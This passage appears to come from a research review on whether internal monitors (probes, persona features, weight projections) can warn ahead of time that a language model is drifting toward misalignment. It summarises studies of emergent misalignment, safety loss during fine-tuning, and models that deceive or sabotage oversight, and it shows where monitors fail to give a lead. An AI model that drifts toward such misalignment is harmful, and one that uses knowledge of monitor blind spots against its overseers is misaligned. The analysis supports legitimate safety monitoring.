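The next table shows the results with a 5% budget. The probes take the model's activations as input, and the untrained rules checked for repeated text or unusually high confidence.

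| Model | Early-warning rate, probe | Best untrained rule | Random alarms | Median lead of probe (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 |
| Llama | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 |
| Mistral | 26% | 20% | 17% | −108 |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes flagged about three times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before a loop as of earlier tokens. On Mistral, flags did not become more common as the loop approached, so the probe gave poor advance warning even though it raised an alarm on 99% of loops. The signal on Apertus and Llama may partly reflect response length, because most healthy responses end before the point where loops typically begin.

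De Negri and colleagues also trained small adapters in the layers below the probe. The adapters more than doubled warning coverage on every model, but mostly by adding flags long before the onset. With the best adapted probe, Apertus's early-warning rate rose only from 66% to 72%, and its median lead reached 232 tokens.

The untrained rules based on the model's confidence warned less often than random alarms, since confidence rises only once the text has begun to repeat. Schirmer and colleagues also found that token log-probabilities were a weak warning signal for wrong math solutions. With about 30% false alarms, log-probabilities caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, while a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90%. Both results concern general confidence in the next token, so they don't show how well the margin between two particular decisions would work as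 a warning signal.

The budget largely determines the lead. With a 1% budget, the median first alarm came 38 tokens after the onset on Apertus and 250 after it on Llama. With a 10% budget, it came 253 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 368 before it on Llama. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds up small warning signs from sentence to sentence and reports leads of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens for loops in reasoning models, but its false-positive rates of 24% to 34% would be far too high for most uses.

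A monitor can also stop giving advance warning without any rise in false alarms, so an operator who checks only the false-alarm rate would miss the failure. On programming and medical prompts, which were absent from the training and validation data, the probes in the table raised alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy responses, but their median first alarm came after the onset on all three models.

### From tokens to updates

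The same protocol can score alarms about slow drift if the tester redefines its terms.

| Term | Repetition loop | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One response | One decision followed through a series of updates |
| Onset | First token of the loop | First update at which the decision flips |
| Healthy case | Response without a loop | Decision that never flips during the series |
| Lead | Tokens | Updates |

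The tester has to date the onset of a flip from the model's behavior, because dating it from the margin would test the margin against itself. A decision with a margin near zero may flip back and forth, so the tester also needs a fixed rule, such as counting a flip only when most of 20 sampled answers have changed. A rule that dates flips later makes every alarm look earlier, so the tester must choose the rule before seeing the alarms.

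Random alarms can have a high early-warning rate even though they miss nearly every flip. Suppose a series has 12 updates and the budget is 5%. For a decision that flips at update 10, random alarms go off before the flip 3.8% of the time and at any point in the series 5% of the time, so their early-warning rate is 75%.

The hardest requirement is running many independent drift runs, in which a model goes through a series of realistic updates. Following 1,000 prompts through one run doesn't provide 1,000 independent cases, since the same updates affect all of them. To certify that false alarms occur in at most 5% of runs without flips, the tester would need at least 59 such runs, plus enough runs with flips to measure how early the warnings come. The runs without flips should include updates that change the model substantially but harmlessly. They also have to be long enough, because a decision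 may flip at the first update after a run ends, and an early warning about it would be counted as a false alarm.

Comparing a model with itself helps calibrate the threshold by showing how often sampling noise alone would raise an alarm. Kaplan sampled 40 model configurations twice and tested each pair of samples for a difference in self-interested answers. Two of the 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance predicts at the 5% level. These comparisons need to cover several servers, because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

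The closest experiment on drift gave almost no advance warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on three held-out datasets. Every ten training steps, their monitor used projections onto seven trait directions to predict the share of misaligned answers. It raised an alarm when the predicted share exceeded 6%, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous when the measured share did. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the first dangerous checkpoint in four, at that checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead time was zero, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.989.

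The choice of threshold helps explain this. A monitor that perfectly predicts the current share of misaligned answers will cross 6% at the same checkpoint as the behavior. A lower alarm threshold might have given some lead, but with more false alarms. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed below 6%. Even if those runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%, and all 12 used the same dataset.

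The results on loops don't show that probes can warn of changes in a model's values. A loop develops within one response while the weights stay fixed, and the text before it may already contain signs of repetition. A model that becomes willing to deceive users after several updates has changed by a different process. De Negri and colleagues tested only loops and left other failures to future work.

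### Why most alarms may be false

When flips are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 decisions, of which 100 will flip. The monitor warns of 60% of the flips and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It gives 60 correct warnings and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so only 60 of 555 alarms, or 11%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% while the monitor still warned of 60% of the flips.

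Tightening the budget usually loses warnings. In the next table, we assume that a drift monitor has the same trade-off as the loop probe on Llama.

| False-alarm budget | Flips with a warning, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 5% | 59 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 72 | 990 | 7% |

Going from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of the false alarms, but also more than two-thirds of the correct warnings.

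An alarm that is right 11% of the time can still be useful, because the decisions it marks are 11 times as likely to flip as the average one. The operator can follow it with a slower test, such as sampling many answers or perturbing the prompt. If that test confirms 90% of the correct warnings and 5% of the false ones, 54 correct and about 25 false warnings remain, so 69% are correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and two readings of the same activations might share most of their errors.

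### Many prompts and several gauges

Every additional reading is another chance of a false alarm. Gao gives the figures for independent readings that each have a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Readings | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The 20 readings could come from one decision across 20 updates or from 20 prompts after one update. If they all rose and fell together, the chance of any false alarm would stay at 5%, so the actual chance depends on how closely the readings are related. An operator who watches 200 prompts with three gauges takes 600 readings after each update. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading, the operator would get an average of six false alarms per update, or 72 over 12 updates.

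One remedy is to divide the budget among the readings. With 20 readings, a 5% budget leaves 0.25% for each. By Gao's formula, certifying that rate takes 1,197 independent healthy cases. A better method is to calibrate the combined alarm directly. The tester divides each gauge's readings by that gauge's noise scale, finds the most alarming value in each healthy run, and sets the threshold from those values. This accounts for any relationship between the readings, and 59 healthy runs are enough for a 5% budget. Adding gauges makes the threshold harder to cross, though, so a gauge that contributes little new information can make the whole system miss more flips.

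Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms from isolated noise, but waiting for them takes time. When De Negri and colleagues required 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens and recalibrated the threshold, the first alarm came no earlier. With monthly updates, waiting for a second alarm would shorten the lead time by a month.

### Whether the lead is long enough

A lead is useful only if it exceeds the time needed to respond. For updates at regular intervals, the condition is

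L × Δ > measurement time + investigation time + rollback time

where L is the lead in updates and Δ is the time between them. If measuring takes 2 days, investigating 7 and rolling back 3, the operator needs more than 12 days. A lead of one update is enough if updates come every two weeks, but not if they come weekly. For loops, a lead of 137 tokens is less than three seconds at 50 tokens a second, so software could stop the response but a person could not review it.

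A median lead does not show how many warnings come too late. Suppose ten flips have leads of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 updates. The median is 2 and eight alarms come before the flip, but if responding takes one and a half updates, only six of those eight come in time. If the same proportion held for the 60 correct warnings in the earlier example, 45 would be usable. A report should therefore give the share of all flips that had a warning in time, counting flips with no alarm in the total.

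Developers can also train a monitor to warn earlier. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an AI agent is likely to fail within a chosen number of steps. When that number was larger, the monitor warned earlier but caught fewer of the steps counted as at risk.

How much lead an operator needs also depends on when the measurement takes place. A developer who measures a new version before releasing it can withhold it, so even a lead of zero is enough. But the developer could also run the prompts and see whether the decisions had flipped, so at this stage the gauge mainly saves money by showing which versions need a full behavioral test, the use Nghiem and colleagues recommend. A longer lead matters more when the operator can't test a change in advance, as when a provider replaces a model without notice or an agent's stored notes grow every day.

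## Evidence on whether margins move before behavior does

In an experiment at OpenAI, an internal reading rose while behavior still looked normal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 answers each and varied the share that was deliberately bad, using either insecure code or subtly incorrect health advice. Emergent misalignment, or bad behavior on unrelated questions, appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The internal reading, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had already risen substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

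The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from 2.1 million. The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in already misaligned models. The researchers scored behavior by giving each model 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

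### Other explanations for the early rise

The experiment trained a separate model on each dose of bad answers, so it doesn't follow one model over time. It can't show whether a model trained on 5% bad answers would become misaligned with more training, and so whether its raised reading was an early warning or a false alarm.

The researchers also chose the feature after they knew about the misalignment. They ranked features by how much their activation had increased in nine misaligned models, steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. This doesn't explain why the feature rose at 5%, but a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong can't choose a feature to monitor this way. Wang and colleagues also ranked features by their activation on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature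 was still among the top 100, along with three sarcasm-related features. A developer using this ranking would have to interpret or monitor about 100 features, each of which could raise false alarms.

In a 5% mixture, 300 of the 6,000 answers are bad, and fine-tuning pushes the model to imitate them along with the rest. A rise in a feature linked to bad advice may only mean that the model has learned to imitate those 300 answers, without moving any further toward broad misalignment.

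Behavior may also have changed in ways the test was too coarse to detect. If a tester samples one answer to each of 44 prompts and none is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as 6.6% (at 95% confidence). The prompts also cover only some kinds of bad behavior. In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the feature was more active and the misalignment score was 0%, but other tests found more deception, hallucination and sabotage of oversight.

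Finally, an internal reading can seem to change before behavior does because it has a finer scale. Suppose the margin against a misaligned answer falls from 8 nats to 5. The chance of such an answer rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, but about three out of four tests with 44 answers would still find none. The margin and the model's true behavior have changed together, and only the count of bad answers lags. The early warning is still useful to an operator, but output log-probabilities might provide it with less effort. A fair test therefore compares the internal reading with an output margin. Kaplan's experiment on medical advice gives reason for caution about apparent leads, because the answers seemed to lag behind the internal readings until he switched off the model's reasoning.

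### Drift of the weights toward a danger direction

Following a single model through training gives better evidence of which moves first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured its weights instead of its activations. They first made a danger direction V by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights. At each step t of the harmless training, they projected the total change in the weights onto that direction:

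p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩

where θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and at step t. To measure behavior, they used a reward model that scores how safe the responses are.

| Phase of training | Projection onto the danger direction | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Rises quickly from 0 to 6 | Falls from 5.0 to 4.0 |
| Later | Rises more slowly | Falls from 4.0 to below 1.0 |

The fastest drift came before the fastest loss of safety, and less than a quarter of the loss occurred in the early phase. But the safety score was falling from the start, so an alarm set at a score of 4.5 would have gone off in the early phase without access to the weights.

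The speed of the drift would have misled an operator, because the drift slowed just as safety began to collapse. The total distance was more informative, but an operator would have to know from earlier runs how much drift the model can tolerate. Wang and colleagues relate the pattern to a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where the model stays mostly safe. Janiak and colleagues found something similar in activations, where the model's output barely changed until a disturbance reached a boundary.

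Some of the projection may also reflect fine-tuning in general. Moving the weights along the danger direction does make the model less safe, but both that direction and the harmless run came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The two training runs could push the weights in partly the same direction because both teach the model to answer whatever it receives. The projection onto a safety direction stayed near zero, but that direction came from a different training method, so this doesn't rule out the overlap. Projecting the drift onto a direction from other harmless fine-tuning would show how much of the rise is specific to danger.

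### Early internal change in many kinds of training

Internal change is often fastest at the start of fine-tuning. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes through a mixture of logic problems and ordinary dialogue. They recomputed the refusal direction at successive checkpoints and measured its angle to the original. In all three models, the direction moved throughout training but most in the early stages, which the researchers attribute to the higher training loss then. The angle doesn't show when refusals began to fail, and a rotation may only make a probe fitted to the original model less accurate, without bringing refusals closer to failing.

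Du and colleagues found better evidence that the drift matters by penalizing changes in each token's projection onto the original refusal direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the safety risks without hurting performance on the training task. Applying a strong penalty early and then removing it helped more, so early drift probably contributes to the loss of safety. However, a strong penalty throughout training also limited what the model learned, and learning less could by itself protect safety.

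Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, directly compared the timing of internal and output changes. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by linking all points closer together than some distance, raising that distance, and recording when clusters merge and when loops appear and disappear. The researchers applied this to activations from 250 prompts, then measured how much the loops and the next-token probabilities changed between checkpoints five training steps apart. For each of three training goals, the table gives the training step at which the internal change peaked, followed by the step at which the output change peaked.

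| Model | Helpful answers | Harmless answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

The internal change peaked one checkpoint earlier than the change in behavior in five of the nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. This is weak evidence that the internal change comes first. One checkpoint is the smallest difference the design can detect, and a peak marks when change is fastest, which may be well after it begins. The nine runs are also less independent than they look. When Malhotra and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds on Gemma, Mistral and a third model, TinyLlama, they couldn't distinguish the early internal changes for the three goals.

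The early peak is also a poor warning sign because it occurs whether training aims at helpful or harmless answers. It shows that the model is changing, but not which way its decisions are moving.

The same experiment shows how a coarse score can make internal changes appear to come before behavioral ones. In the three models without earlier instruction tuning, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2% to 3% throughout, or one or two refusals out of 60 prompts. This rate alone would suggest that the activations changed without any change in behavior. But the next-token probabilities were also changing, and in Gemma and Mistral that change peaked within one checkpoint of the change in activations.

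### How further training wears away safety

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) examined how much harmless training it takes to undo safety training. They taught a model to respond safely to harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary instructions. Harmfulness hardly changed with small amounts of this data, rose fastest over an intermediate range, and then leveled off.

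A steady fall in margins could produce this sudden loss of safety. Suppose the margins of different prompts follow a bell curve that moves toward zero and then past it at a constant speed. Few decisions flip at first, many flip as the middle of the curve crosses zero, and few are left to flip at the end. The harmfulness scores can't show whether this happened.

In the study, a linear probe applied to Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in each of three versions of the model, even though the versions behaved very differently.

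| Version of the model | Responses to harmful prompts judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 92.5% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | 44.6% |
| Trained on explanations specific to each request | 35.6% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the probe may have relied on differences in topic or phrasing, because the two sets of prompts came from different datasets. Either way, an operator who watched only the probe's accuracy would not have noticed these differences in behavior.

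The perplexity of the training responses was a better guide to how much safety a model would lose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and the researchers computed it with the original model, before safety training. Lower perplexity was associated with a smaller rise in harmfulness during later fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 when they pooled all the results.

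In another experiment, they trained four versions of Alpaca-7B on safe responses chosen in different ways, then fine-tuned all four on harmless data.

| How they chose the safe responses | Harmful responses at first | Harmful responses after further training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |
| Combined safety and helpfulness score | 13.3% | 60.8% |
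| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |

The version with the lowest perplexity gave more harmful responses than any other version at first and fewer than any other at the end. Anyone using an initial behavioral test to choose the most durable version would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The differences are modest, though, and perplexity doesn't indicate when a particular decision will flip.

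### A replication that found no reliable internal signal

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition during emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted the misaligned ones.

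Their internal reading detects sharp turns in the path of the small matrices that LoRA adds to the model. If vₜ is the vector of added weights at step t, the reading is

cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

This value is −1 when the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. A sharp transition should therefore appear as a spike.

The model did become misaligned, and the reading spiked near step 200 of the first phase. But the spike didn't match the timing of the misaligned answers, and it didn't recur in the later phases. Instead, the reading rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The size of the training gradients was no more reliable.

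Rao and colleagues also found that response length explained much of the apparent recovery. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the model was then harder to make misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Length can't explain the original misalignment, which also appeared in runs that began with risky advice, before the model had seen any safe answers.

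This result counts strongly against using such transitions as an alarm. The researchers followed the same model over time, including phases in which it improved, and saw that the internal signal also fluctuated when no danger was approaching. But they tested one model, mostly on one dataset, and they measured turns in the weights instead of a margin or a projection onto a persona direction. A margin could shrink steadily while the weights moved in a straight line, and their measure would show no spike. The result therefore doesn't contradict the rise of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

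### Misalignment after the task is learned

Progress on the training task may be a simpler warning sign. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and trained a matching copy of each on secure code. At successive checkpoints, they scored completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model did not score significantly worse than its matching copy.

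Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, which makes seven misaligned runs in total.

| Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
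| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop training, or run a full safety test, when progress on the task levels off. An alarm set at 90% of the task would have gone off by the last safe checkpoint in five of the seven runs. The developer would have to estimate the final skill level in advance to set this alarm.

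But the other 17 of the 24 runs never became misaligned. If those models also learned the task, task progress would have raised a false alarm in all 17. Task progress also doesn't indicate which safety decision is close to flipping, so it is more useful for deciding when to run tests than as a substitute for them.

The 93% figure may also put the onset too late. Schreiber and Goldstein used the latest checkpoint without a significant difference, so one chance result late in training could delay the apparent onset. Each test used 720 completions and could have missed a smaller change. Timing also varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B stayed safe until step 24 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other, so a forecast based on one run could have been off by a factor of two for the other.

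Other changes in behavior may appear before harmful answers do. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment degraded last during this kind of fine-tuning, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If that holds more widely, testing answers for changes in style and persona could give some warning without access to activations.

An accurate internal monitor doesn't guarantee a lead either. The trait monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues missed only 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 2.0% of the safe ones, but its median lead was zero. They say it may also need recalibration if the architecture, update method or training length changes.

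### Long conversations between agents

A model's weights stay fixed during a long interaction, so any internal change comes from the accumulated context. *Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 conversations, each among ten agents running on Qwen3-8B. It counted three kinds of failure: losing track of the task, stepping outside an assigned role, and relying on outdated information. Three language models labeled 14,832 turns, and the researchers compared the agent's activations on each turn with directions derived from descriptions of its task, its role and the current state of the work. The average similarity was 0.81 on sound turns and 0.43 on failed ones.

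They report that 87% of failures occurred within two turns of the similarity falling below 0.55, and suggest that the internal change came first. But "within two turns" can include failures on the same turn that similarity fell below the cutoff. The cutoff also lies between the averages for sound and failed turns, so many drops below it would coincide with a failure even if the score gave no warning. In one example, similarity to the assigned role fell from 0.83 to 0.39 between turns 42 and 47, and at turn 47 an agent began answering user queries outside its role. If similarity fell by the same amount each turn, it first dropped below 0.55 at turn 46, one turn before the failure.

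There may also be gaps in the record. The labeled turns average 74 per conversation, although each conversation had more than 100 turns.

The 87% figure is the share of failures that had a crossing beforehand. An operator needs the share of crossings that lead to a failure, which could be far lower. Suppose there were 1,000 failures, and 870 of them each had a separate crossing nearby. If every crossing triggered an alarm, 87% of alarms would be right if the score crossed the cutoff 1,000 times in total, but only about 17% would be right if it crossed 5,000 times. Both cases are compatible with the 87% figure, so it doesn't establish how useful the alarm would be.

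The score may also fall because the text has already drifted, since an agent that writes about the wrong task will probably have activations less similar to those for the right one. The Assistant Axis has a similar limitation, because its projection depends mostly on the user's latest message. Pramanik and colleagues found that removing the task, role and state directions lowered accuracy on a memory test by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random directions. The directions therefore affect performance, but this doesn't show that they change before performance does.

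### From experiments to deployed models

In all of these experiments, the researchers caused the change themselves, by fine-tuning a model or setting up conversations. Following a deployed model until one of its decisions flipped would be a more realistic test. Two studies of live services did part of this. Chauvin and colleagues followed commercial endpoints for months, but their prompt was a single letter, which didn't involve any safety decision. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a large change in ChatGPT-5's behavior between August and October, but it compared answers rather than margins.

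A combined study could record refusal margins on a fixed set of prompts every day and sample enough answers to determine when each decision flips. It would also have to keep the prompts whose decisions never flip. If the provider also allows access to activations, the researchers could test whether a projection moves before the output margin does, not just before the count of bad answers does.
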